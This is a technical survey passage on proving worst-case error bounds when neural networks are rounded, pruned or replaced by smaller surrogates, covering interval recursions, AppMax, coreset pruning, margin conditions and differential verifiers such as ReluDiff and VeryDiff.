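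*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents a joint method that needs less computation. A stack of bilinear layers is equivalent to one very large tensor, and the algorithm truncates this tensor without writing it out. It first works up from the input, rotating each layer so that all but the last preserve lengths. It then works down from the output to find how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole network, and drops those that contribute least. The running time grows linearly with depth.

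The algorithm was tested on a three-layer model for SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs. The model's test accuracy was about 85%, against 87% for a comparable ReLU network. The algorithm removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss. Ordinary singular values, which treat each layer in isolation, gave the four sets of hidden dimensions effective sizes between 83 and 229, whereas the joint method gave sizes between 2 and 13. A worst-case analysis that truncates one layer at a time may therefore keep many directions that later layers do not use.

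The accuracy figures are again test-set results, but the algorithm also has a guarantee. If each truncation discards a small enough share of the squared norm, the truncated network's tensor differs from the original by at most a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ in Frobenius norm. The permitted share is $\epsilon^2/(2^{L+1}-1)$, because the unfolded network contains $2^{L+1}-1$ truncations. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. A bound on the output does follow from theirs, though. With a constant 1 appended to the input, the error on a ball of radius $r$ is at most

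$$\epsilon\, \lVert T \rVert_F\, (1+r^2)^{2^{L-1}},$$

where $\lVert T \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the full tensor. For three layers the last factor is 16 at radius 1 and about 104 million at radius 10.

The factor reflects the highest degree the architecture allows, which is eight, but the trained SVHN model seems to make limited use of high-degree terms. In its first two layers, interactions with the constant coordinate made up about 90% of the norm, so those layers were close to linear and the whole network was closer to a quadratic function. Its error may therefore grow much more slowly than the bound on inputs of moderate size. On large enough inputs, even small high-degree terms dominate, and a guarantee for the whole ball has to include them.

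## Rounding and shrinking small ReLU networks

Each unit in a ReLU network switches on for some inputs and off for others, so no single eigenvalue or singular value gives the worst-case error of a surrogate. Rounding the weights is a good test case because the architecture stays the same and we know exactly how much each weight changes. The same analysis covers any change to the weights, including setting some to zero, though rounding itself doesn't make a network easier to interpret.

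Šíma and Vidnerová rounded the weights of a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 ReLU units, and ten logits. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 left its test accuracy at 98.30%. They measure error as the sum of the absolute changes in the ten logits. Their input domain is the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, most of which look like noise.

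### Passing intervals through the layers

The bound comes from a recursion that starts at the pixels and works towards the logits. Suppose the activation of each unit $i$ that feeds unit $j$ lies between 0 and $b_i$. If unit $j$ has weights $w_{ji}$ and bias $w_{j0}$, its own activation is at most

$$b_j = \max\Bigl(0,\; w_{j0} + \sum_{w_{ji}>0} w_{ji} b_i\Bigr).$$

Now let rounding change each weight to $\tilde w_{ji} = w_{ji} + \delta_{ji}$, and suppose it changes the activation of unit $i$ by an amount between $\alpha_i \le 0$ and $\beta_i \ge 0$. The pre-activation of unit $j$ then rises by at most

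$$\beta'_j = \delta_{j0} + \sum_{\delta_{ji}>0} \delta_{ji} b_i + \sum_{\tilde w_{ji}>0} \tilde w_{ji} \beta_i + \sum_{\tilde w_{ji}<0} \tilde w_{ji} \alpha_i .$$

The first two terms are the error from rounding this unit's bias and weights, and the other two are error carried over from the previous layer. A symmetric formula gives the largest fall, $\alpha'_j$. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the change in the activation lies in the same interval, extended if necessary to include zero.

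Suppose a unit A computes $\max(0,\, 0.84x_1 - 0.36x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Rounding its weights to one decimal place gives 0.8 and −0.4. Both weights fall by 0.04, so the pre-activation can fall by up to 0.08 but never rise. A's error interval is therefore $[-0.08, 0]$, and its activation is at most 0.84.

A second unit B multiplies A's activation by 2.34, which rounds to 2.3. The new error is at worst $-0.04 \times 0.84 = -0.0336$ and the inherited error is at worst $2.3 \times (-0.08) = -0.184$, so B's interval is $[-0.2176, 0]$. The true worst error has magnitude 0.2032, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The interval is too wide because the new error is largest when $x_2 = 0$ and the inherited error is largest when $x_2 = 1$.

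The overestimate is only 7% here, but it can be much larger. If we add an exact copy of A and connect it to B with weight −2.34, the two cancel, and B's pre-activation is zero on every input, before and after rounding. The recursion still gives $[-0.2176, 0.2176]$, because it allows A and its copy to receive different inputs.

In the MNIST network, this happens thousands of times. The widest error interval reaches about 0.016 in the first layer, 2.7 in the second and 85 in the third. The first-layer intervals are exact for the pre-activations because the pixels can vary independently. The interval for each second-layer unit then adds up 2,000 worst cases, although no single image produces them all, and the interval for each logit adds up 1,000 more.

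The narrowest interval for any logit is −57.6 to 58.6, so the bound on the summed error is at least 580. The largest error on any of the 70,000 MNIST images was 0.033, more than 17,000 times smaller. Šíma and Vidnerová conclude that the bound is unusable in practice. Verifiers that directly track the difference between two networks can keep some of the cancellation that is lost with separate intervals.

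### Why the exact maximum is hard to compute

Their proof of NP-hardness starts from a known NP-complete puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables, and asks whether some assignment makes exactly one variable true in every clause. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1. For a clause with variables $p$, $q$ and $r$, build three ReLU units and add their outputs:

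$$Y = \max(0, p-q-r) + \max(0, q-p-r) + \max(0, r-p-q).$$

At most one of the three terms can be positive. For example, the first two arguments sum to $-2r$, which is never above zero, so they cannot both be positive. $Y$ is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 only when one variable is 1 and the other two are 0. The output unit adds the clause values. Some input makes this total equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could find the network's maximum output could solve the puzzle.

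Finding the largest error caused by rounding is at least as hard as finding the original network's largest output. Rounding the output unit's weights to zero makes the surrogate always return zero, so its error equals the original output. The proof works for output weights of any size, so rounding them to zero can be a small change. It also covers pruning, since removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero.

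NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular trained network may be easier. But unless P = NP, no general formula can be as fast to compute as the one for a bilinear layer.

### Searching around the data with AppMax

Šíma and Vidnerová's alternative, AppMax, solves the problem exactly on small pieces of the input domain. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. For a given image, AppMax records which units are active in the original and in the rounded network, and whether rounding raised or lowered each logit. All inputs with the same record form a convex polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, with one linear inequality for each unit. The summed error is linear on this polytope, so a linear program finds its exact maximum there.

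For the three-layer network rounded to 16 bits, AppMax solved one linear program for each of the 70,000 images and found a largest error of 0.099, three times the largest error on the images themselves. Šíma and Vidnerová then repeated the comparison at lower precision with 10,000 images.

| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Largest error on the images | Largest error found by AppMax |
|---|---|---|---|
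| 16 | 98.30% | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 40 | 86 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 301 | 479 |

Going from 16 to 6 bits made the largest error on the images about 1,600 times larger without changing the accuracy at all.

AppMax covers every input in the polytopes it searches, including untested ones, but not the rest of the box. Its result is therefore a guarantee only near the data. The worst-case error over the whole box lies between 0.1 and several hundred, and AppMax gives only a lower bound on it.

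Coverage also shrinks as networks grow. In a convolutional network with many more units, the polytopes were so small that AppMax raised the largest error only from 0.0135 to 0.0148. Each linear program took about 250 seconds, compared with 8 for the smaller network. Using fewer images saves time, and the estimate improved little after the first few thousand.

A variant of AppMax searches each polytope for an input that the two networks classify differently. At 16 bits, it found one for about 91% of 5,000 images, but these inputs were close to ties, with both networks giving each of the two competing digits an average probability of 0.28. At 4 bits, it found one for a similar share, 89%, but the networks disagreed much more strongly. The original network gave its preferred digit an average probability of 0.57, while the rounded network gave that digit 0.08.

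### Designing the small network around its bound

All of these calculations take the surrogate as given. Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2024), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, instead choose the weights of a smaller network $g$ to minimize a worst-case bound on its distance from the original $f$. For every input in a box, the result satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert^2 \le \gamma_x \lVert x \rVert^2 + \gamma,$$

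and the method minimizes a weighted sum of $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma$.

The method relies on an exact description of ReLU that uses only linear and quadratic conditions. A number $y$ equals $\max(0,s)$ if and only if $y \ge 0$, $y \ge s$ and $y(y-s) = 0$. The method applies these conditions to every unit in both networks, adds the limits on the input, and searches for a weighted combination of them all that implies the error bound. Finding the combination's weights, called multipliers, is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve.

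The bound is looser than the true error for two reasons. First, it must also hold for numbers that satisfy the combined condition but that no input produces. Second, Drummond and colleagues restrict some of the multipliers, because the multipliers and the small network's weights are both unknown and their products make the problem non-convex. The restriction removes these products, but it also means that the chosen network may not be the best of its size.

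The tests used very small networks. The first had one input between −10 and 10, ten hidden ReLU units with random weights, and one output. Surrogates with one to nine hidden units replaced it. The observed worst error was always well below the bound. The bound fell steadily as the surrogate grew, but the observed worst error rose between one unit and two. Choosing the surrogate with the smallest bound therefore does not guarantee the smallest error.

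The second network had four hidden layers of four units, and the surrogate had three layers of three. For comparison, Drummond and colleagues pruned the original by deleting the 32 smallest of its 56 weights. The pruned network returned a constant, while the optimized surrogate followed some of the original's variation. They did not retrain the pruned network, though retraining could have recovered some of its performance.

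The guarantee adds little when the network has a single input. Both functions are piecewise linear, so their largest difference must occur at a kink or an endpoint, and checking about 20 points would give the exact worst-case error of the first example. A guarantee would be far more valuable for a network with hundreds of inputs, but Drummond and colleagues kept to small examples, partly because semidefinite programs scale badly.

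*Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) bounds the worst-case error over any closed and bounded input set, using either Lipschitz constants or reachability analysis, the kind of calculation that verifiers perform. It applies the bound to a model of a robotic arm and to network compression.

Lipschitz constants can extend test results to untested inputs. If $f-g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and every input in the set lies within distance $h$ of a tested one, the worst-case error is at most the largest tested error plus $Kh$. Testing inputs this densely is practical for an arm with a few joint angles. But for images of 784 pixels, even a grid with two values per pixel has about $10^{236}$ points.

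### Merging similar units

Larger networks need a cheaper method. Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, merge hidden units that do nearly the same thing, and use geometry to bound the error. Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$v(x) = \sum_i c_i \max(0,\, a_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and take the units with positive $c_i$ first. Draw a line segment from the origin to the point $c_i(a_i, b_i)$ for each unit. The set of all sums of one point from each segment is a polytope called a zonotope. The combined output of these units at $x$ is the largest value of $a \cdot x + b$ over all points $(a,b)$ in the zonotope. The units with negative $c_i$ have a zonotope of their own.

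Suppose every point of the original zonotope is within distance $H$ of some point of the surrogate's zonotope, and every point of the surrogate's is within $H$ of some point of the original (the smallest such $H$ is the Hausdorff distance). Moving a point $(a,b)$ by $H$ changes $a \cdot x + b$ by at most $H$ times the length of the vector $(x,1)$. The two outputs therefore differ by at most $H\sqrt{r^2+1}$ on a ball of radius $r$.

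For example, the single unit $\max(0, 2x+0.2)$ can replace $\max(0,x) + \max(0,x+0.2)$. The Hausdorff distance is just under 0.1, so the bound is 0.14 for $r = 1$ and 1.0 for $r = 10$. The true worst-case error is 0.1 in both cases, at $x = -0.1$. The bound grows with the radius even though this surrogate is exact outside a short interval.

TropNNC sorts the segments into clusters and replaces each cluster with its sum. For a single output, the error on the ball is at most

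$$\sqrt{r^2+1}\, \sum_i \min\bigl(\lVert c_i(a_i,b_i)\rVert,\; \delta_{\max}\bigr),$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from a segment's endpoint to the centre of its cluster. If all the units in each cluster are identical, the bound is zero. With several outputs, a merged unit has to use the same input weights for all of them, so the algorithm looks for the best compromise and the bound is looser.

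The paper also has a theorem for deep networks, but its bound contains products of layer norms and an unspecified constant raised to the power of the layer's depth, so it can't be calculated for an actual network. Fotopoulos and colleagues expect the bound to be loose, since it would be tight only if a single input produced the worst case in every layer at once.

The experiments instead measure accuracy after shrinking, without retraining. Keeping 5% of the units in the final hidden layer of a small MNIST network lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 97.1%. Shrinking VGG, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 data set, from 14.7 million to 3.6 million parameters lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.0%. CUP, an earlier clustering method, reached only 16.0% at the same size.

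TropNNC did much worse on ResNet18, a network with residual connections, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Removing 6% of the network's parameters lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 41.7%. Fotopoulos and colleagues suggest that simplifying each correction in isolation, as TropNNC does, may not be the best way to simplify the sum of the correction and the input. If so, transformers could have the same problem, since they also add each sublayer's output to its input.

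### Pruning by random sampling

Some pruning methods pick units at random but give a guarantee for every input in a ball. They use a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for a larger set. *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets* (Mussay, Braverman and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the weighted sum of activations that one layer passes to a unit in the next. Each unit in the earlier layer has an input weight vector $p$ of length at most $\alpha$, a non-negative output weight $w(p)$, and a non-decreasing activation function $\phi$ such as ReLU. The inputs lie in a ball of radius $\beta$.

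The largest contribution unit $p$ can make is $w(p)\,\phi(\beta \lVert p \rVert)$. The algorithm draws $m$ units at random, with probabilities proportional to these contributions. Each time it draws a unit, it adds $w(p)$ divided by $m$ times the unit's probability to that unit's new output weight, so that the weighted sum is correct on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pruned sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the original on every input in the ball, provided that

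$$m \ge \frac{c\,t}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(d \log t + \log\frac1\delta\Bigr), \qquad t = \phi(\alpha\beta) \sum_p w(p).$$

$c$ is an unspecified constant of at least 1, $d$ measures complexity and grows with the number of inputs, and $t$ is an upper limit on the sum. The probability is only over the random draw of units. If the draw succeeds, the bound holds for every input in the ball, including adversarial ones. One extension handles negative weights, and another picks the same units for the whole next layer, so the other units can be removed.

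Mussay and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee is possible for relative error. If every unit in a layer has some input that activates it alone, dropping any unit makes the surrogate return zero on that input, where the true output is positive. The relative error there is 100%, so a surrogate with a smaller relative error everywhere must keep every unit.

In the paper's experiments, the method removed 90% of LeNet-300-100, an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and accuracy improved slightly. The theorem does not explain this success or certify the pruning of this network. It applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1, so with $d = 784$ and $t = 2$ it requires more than 1,000 draws from a layer of 300 units. With $t = 3$ and an error of 0.3, it requires about 28,700. The formula does show that a very wide layer with few inputs has a small coreset.

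Mussay, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Independent Structured Pruning of Neural Networks via Coresets*, extend the method to convolutional networks, including ResNet50 on ImageNet, and report results comparable to the best channel-pruning methods of the time. In practice, they fix the size of the smaller network first and derive the error from it. They also say the method guarantees the same accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the theorem does not imply this, because it bounds the change in one layer's sums, and even a small change can reverse a close decision.

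### Deterministic and probabilistic rounding bounds

A computer also rounds the result of every addition and multiplication. In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) compare worst-case bounds on this error with bounds that hold with high probability. They measure the backward error, the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make exact arithmetic give the computed output. Multiplying the backward error by the network's condition number, which measures how sensitive the output is to such changes, gives an approximate bound on the output's relative error.

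Let $u$ be the largest relative error of a single operation, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for 16-bit ones. For a layer with $n$ inputs, the main term of the bound is $u$ times a factor that depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Factor | Factor for $n = 784$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every rounding error may be as harmful as possible | $n$ | 784 |
| Rounding errors average zero, whatever the earlier errors were | $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ | $28\lambda$ |
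| In addition, weights and inputs behave like independent random numbers, and the weights average zero | about 2.5 | 2.5 |

The activation function adds a further term, which becomes large where the function is nearly flat, as tanh is for large inputs.

The second bound holds for a single sum with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$, where $\lambda$ sets the confidence level. Beuzeville and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments, which makes this expression negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that setting. Their fully connected test network has 897,000 weights, and 99% confidence for the whole network requires $\lambda \approx 6.2$. The factor for 784 inputs is then about 173, only 4.5 times smaller than the deterministic factor.

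On networks trained to classify clothing images, the third bound was closest to the measured errors, and the second was still rather pessimistic. But the third rests on the strongest assumptions, since training makes weights depend on each other. The second needs no assumption about the weights, and its assumption about rounding holds in the matrix products if the hardware rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities.

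The $\sqrt n$ bound does not apply to the worst-case error from rounding stored weights. It holds for one computation on one input, when the rounding errors do not systematically add up on that input. Stored weights are rounded once, and an adversary who knows the errors can choose an input on which they do add up.

Suppose rounding changes each of 784 weights by a random amount between $-h$ and $h$. On an image with every pixel at 0.5, the errors mostly cancel and the weighted sum changes by about $8h$. An image with pixels at 1 where the weight rose and at 0 where it fell changes the sum by about $196h$, which is 24 times as much.

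## From a logit error to a guaranteed prediction

Rounding the MNIST network's weights to 6 bits changed its logits considerably but not its accuracy. Whether a logit error can change a prediction depends on the margin. An inequality relating the two turns a bound on the logit error into a guarantee about the predicted class.

### The margin condition

Let $f_c(x)$ and $g_c(x)$ be the network's and the surrogate's logits for class $c$, and suppose that no logit is off by more than $e$ anywhere in the input domain. If the surrogate picks class $a$ on some input, then for every other class $b$

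$$f_a - f_b \;\ge\; (g_a - e) - (g_b + e) \;=\; (g_a - g_b) - 2e .$$

The surrogate's margin is the smallest of the gaps $g_a - g_b$. If it exceeds $2e$, the right-hand side is positive for every $b$, so the network picks class $a$ too. The factor of 2 can't be reduced if we know only $e$, because the network's logit for $a$ could be $e$ lower than the surrogate's while its logit for the runner-up is $e$ higher.

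Once $e$ has been computed for the whole domain, checking an input only requires running the surrogate, which usually takes less compute than the network. The inequality also works with $f$ and $g$ swapped, but then the check uses the network's margin, and anyone who has run both functions can compare their predictions directly.

Two refinements lower the threshold. If the difference between logits $a$ and $b$ is off by at most $e_{ab}$, a gap larger than $e_{ab}$ guarantees their order. The bound $e_{ab}$ is never more than $2e$, and it can be far smaller, as when the surrogate drops the same term from two classes of a bilinear layer. If $e$ instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole error vector, a margin above $\sqrt2\,e$ is enough, because the error in $g_a - g_b$ is the dot product of the error vector with a vector of length $\sqrt2$ that has 1 in position $a$, −1 in position $b$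 and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a surrogate gives classes A, B and C the logits 3, 2 and −1. The gap between A and B is 1, and between A and C it is 4.

| What is known about the error | Gap needed, A over B | Gap needed, A over C | Is A guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each logit is off by at most 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| The error vector has length at most 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
| A − B is off by at most 0.3 and A − C by at most 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |

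A network with logits 2.4, 2.6 and −1 fits the description in the first row and picks B. Its error vector has length 0.85, so the second row rules it out.

Šíma and Vidnerová measure error as the sum of the absolute errors of all the logits. If $e$ bounds this sum, a margin above $e$ guarantees that the two networks make the same prediction. In the regions that AppMax searched at 16 bits, the original and rounded networks therefore agree wherever the margin exceeds 0.1, which fits the finding that they disagreed only on near-ties. With the interval bounds for the whole box, the margin would have to be well over 100 to guarantee agreement.

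### Confidence and margin

People more often see a classifier's probabilities than its logits. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove a simple conversion. Suppose softmax gives class $a$ a probability of at least $p$. By the definition of softmax,

$$(1-p)\,e^{z_a} \;\ge\; p \sum_{b \ne a} e^{z_b} \;\ge\; p\, e^{z_b}$$

for any single rival $b$, where the $z$'s are the logits. Taking logarithms gives

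$$z_a - z_b \;\ge\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

| Top probability | Margin is at least | Logit error must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.1 | 8.1 |

With two classes the conversion is exact. With more, the margin can be larger than the value computed from the top probability, because the other classes share the remaining probability. In a ten-class problem, a margin of 2.2 can occur with a top probability of only 0.5. Checking the margin directly certifies some inputs that a confidence threshold misses. When the top probability is below one half, the logarithm is negative, so checking the margin is the only option. This is often the case when a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

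Confidence here means only the gap between logits, so the argument holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated. Multiplying all the logits of both functions by ten would make both far more confident, but it would also multiply the error by ten, so the argument would certify the same inputs.

### Why some inputs always stay uncertified

No error bound $e > 0$, however small, can certify the whole of a connected domain, such as a ball or a box, if the surrogate predicts at least two classes there. The logits change continuously along any path inside the domain from an input assigned to class A to one assigned to class B, so A ties with another class at the point where it stops being the highest. The margin is zero at that point and smaller than $2e$ close to it.

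The two functions can agree on an input that the bound does not certify. If the network's logits are exactly twice the surrogate's, the two predict the same class on every input, even though the error is large and the margin condition fails near every boundary. But if their decision boundaries differ, they disagree on the inputs between the boundaries, and a tighter bound would not remove those disagreements.

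An error bound's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the domain it leaves uncertified. For example, suppose the input is a number between −1 and 1 and the surrogate's two logits are $x$ and $-x$. The margin is $2|x|$, so an error bound of 0.05 on each logit leaves the inputs between −0.05 and 0.05 uncertified, which is 5% of the domain. Halving the error bound halves that share.

In high dimensions, the uncertified share depends on how one measures the domain. Most of the volume of a box of images is noise, so the share by volume may differ greatly from the share among photographs. One can instead run the surrogate on a sample of real inputs and count how many have a margin below $2e$. This gives only a statistical estimate of the uncertified share, but the guarantee for each certified input is still proven. If the domain is finite and small enough to enumerate, as it is for a transformer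 that picks the largest of four numbers, the count is exact and gives a lower bound on accuracy.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

The margin condition is useful only when $e$ is small. Computing a range for each network's output separately and then subtracting the ranges gives a very large $e$, because this method ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input.

Differential verification bounds the difference directly. ReluDiff, a tool that Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced, pairs each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and works through the layers in step. If a unit has the value $n$ in the first network and $n'$ in the second, and its outgoing weights are $w$ and $w'$, the difference it passes on is

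$$w'n' - wn \;=\; w'(n'-n) + (w'-w)\,n .$$

These are the inherited and new errors of Šíma and Vidnerová's recursion. That recursion keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. ReluDiff instead keeps linear expressions in the inputs for as long as possible, so that terms can cancel in later layers.

ReLU is the difficult step. If both units in a pair are active on every input in the region, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always inactive, it becomes zero. If either unit can switch on or off within the region, ReluDiff replaces at least part of the expression with fixed numbers, which loses some of the dependence on the inputs. When the final bound is too wide, the tool splits the region in two and tries again, because fewer units switch in a smaller region. It splits along the input that seems to influence the difference most, which may not be the input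 that influences the output most.

In a test on two copies of the same network, ReluDiff proved in less than a second that their outputs are equal, while a verifier designed for single networks ran for several hours without proving it.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tightens the bounds at the ReLU step. In one example, a unit computes $1.9x_1 - 1.9x_2$, with weights that round to 2 and −2 and inputs between −2 and 2. Before ReLU, rounding changes the unit's value by $0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. After ReLU, the older tool keeps only those two numbers. NeuroDiff keeps $0.05x_1 - 0.05x_2$, give or take 0.2, which is a band half as wide that still depends on the inputs. It also gives some of these differences their own variables, so a difference that reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs can partly cancel. The full example network has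 two hidden layers of two units each, and the bounds on its output difference shrink as follows.

| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges, subtracted | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff without new variables | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff | −1.65 | 1.18 |

Paulsen and his co-authors cut the weights of 49 real networks from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove 842 statements that the output changes by less than a chosen amount. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, while neither of the two existing tools in the comparison proved more than 413. The table shows some of these results and some from later work. The collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, advise pilots on how to steer clear of another aircraft.

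| Source | Networks | Input domain | Statement | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulsen and colleagues, *ReluDiff* | 45 collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units | Regions from earlier safety studies | One score changes by less than 0.05 | 123 of 142 |
| Paulsen and colleagues, *ReluDiff* | MNIST, 3 layers of 100 or 2 layers of 512 | Test images with every pixel free to move 3 grey levels out of 255 | One logit changes by less than 1 | 200 of 200 |
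| Paulsen and colleagues, *ReluDiff* | MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | Same | Same | 22 of 100 |
| Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, *NeuroDiff* | MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | Test images with 24 pixels free to take any value | Same | 99 of 100 |
| Teuber and colleagues | MNIST, 2 layers of 100, with 5% of units pruned | Test images with every pixel free to move 3 to 6 levels, or 15 to 24 pixels free to take any value | Every logit changes by less than 1 | 352 of 701 |

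The first four rows do not guarantee the same prediction, because they bound the error in only one logit and another class's logit might change by more. The last row covers all ten logits, so by the margin condition the pruned network predicts the same class as the original for every input in a certified region where either network's margin exceeds 2. A top probability of 0.89 guarantees a margin above 2.

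All the MNIST results are local guarantees, because each region surrounds one test image. The collision-avoidance regions are much larger parts of the input space, which is feasible partly because there are only five inputs to split. Both tools also require the two networks to have the same layout. They can treat a pruned connection as a weight of zero, but they cannot pair the units of a ReLU network with, for example, a short list of eigenvectors.

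### Agreement wherever the network is confident

To give guarantees on large regions, Teuber and colleagues propose δ-Top-1 equivalence. A second network is δ-Top-1 equivalent to a first on a region if both pick the same class for every input there to which the first gives a top probability of at least δ. This builds on *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which concerns whether a single network's confident predictions stay the same under small changes to the input.

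The threshold affects whether the property can be proved, as well as how likely it is to be true. Suppose the first network puts its chosen class ahead of a rival by at least $t$, and the difference bound allows that lead to shrink by up to $D$. The second network's lead is then at least $t - D$. Requiring agreement everywhere means setting $t = 0$, so this lower bound becomes $-D$, which proves nothing. In line with this, when Teuber and colleagues tried to prove agreement everywhere in small regions around MNIST images, tracking the difference slightly reduced the number of successful proofs, from 895 to 885 on one set of problems and from 1,433 to 1,401 on another, because the extra work took time. When they instead tried to bound the change in the logits, tracking the difference raised the number from 23 to the 352 in the table.

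Their tool, VeryDiff, writes every unit's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. The possible values form a zonotope, the same kind of shape as in TropNNC. Both networks share the variables that represent the input, and a third zonotope bounds the difference between the networks. For each pair of classes $k$ and $j$, a linear program computes the largest lead that the second network could give $j$ over $k$ when the first network puts $k$ ahead of every other class by at least $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$. If this lead is never positive for any pair, the property holds. Otherwise, VeryDiff splits the region and repeats the calculation. The linear program can succeed where a single error bound fails because it accounts for the first network's lead and the difference coming from the same input.

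The main test used small networks that sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They had 16 inputs and two or four hidden layers, with 40 to 160 hidden units in total. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the units and retrained briefly, which gave 40 surrogates. The domains were boxes whose extent in each input ranged from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 0.9999999. The 1,600 combinations, each with a ten-minute limit, gave the following results.

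| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement proved | 77 | 5% |
| Disagreement found on a confident input | 1,427 | 89% |
| Undecided | 96 | 6% |

α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved only 18. The number of disagreements is more informative about surrogates, because each one is an actual input on which the original network is confident and the pruned network picks another class. A better verifier could therefore add at most 96 proofs.

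Pruning had badly damaged 17 of the 40 surrogates, lowering their accuracy by at least 18 percentage points, so disagreements there are no surprise. The other 23 stayed within 1.1 points of the original. Even if every problem involving a damaged surrogate ended in a disagreement, those problems would account for only 680 disagreements, so at least 747 came from surrogates nearly as accurate as the original on test data. However, the boxes let every input vary independently, so some of the disagreements may occur at combinations of measurements that no collision would produce.

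The 77 proofs also vary in usefulness. For a network with two layers of 20 units, pruned by 10% and retrained for one pass through the data, VeryDiff proved agreement wherever the original's confidence was at least 0.9. Other proofs needed much higher confidence thresholds, and a proof at 0.9999999 covers only inputs with a margin above 16. If no input in the box reaches the threshold, the property is vacuously true.

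Success rates were higher on a simpler task, distinguishing two varieties of rice using seven measurements. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 statements for networks that were only pruned and 347 of 1,152 for networks that were also retrained. The benefit of tracking the difference fell as the weights moved further apart, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

These guarantees depend on the original network's confidence, so a user has to run the original to know whether they apply. If the surrogate is meant to replace the original, it would be more convenient to prove that the original makes the same prediction wherever the surrogate is confident. The same method works, but this requires a separate proof.

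All of these networks are tiny by current standards. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which applies the same technique to the global robustness of a single network, reports that existing verifiers for that property handle at most tens of neurons, while tools for local robustness handle thousands. Teuber and colleagues also warn that current equivalence verifiers don't account for floating-point rounding in a principled way, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not strictly hold for the program that runs.

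### Agreement on most of a region

A worst-case statement fails if a single input violates it. SimCert, from Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, instead proves that the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\gamma$ of the region. It finds two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, much as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the input as random, with independent coordinates, and works out the mean and variance $\sigma^2$ of each linear function. Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that the upper function exceeds its mean by $t$ or more to

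$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac23 M t}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest possible deviation from the mean. Setting $t$ to the distance between the mean and $\varepsilon$ bounds the share of inputs above the limit, and the same calculation for the lower function bounds the share below $-\varepsilon$. No sampling is involved, so the result is a proof about the share.

An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of each input but not its variance. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, switching to Bernstein's inequality raised the average amount by which the values of 15 chosen pixels could change, at 99.99% confidence, from 0.021 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

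The gain over a worst-case guarantee was smaller. Li and colleagues pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 units and let 30 pixels vary.

| Share pruned | Allowed output change | Radius, every input | Radius, 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19% |

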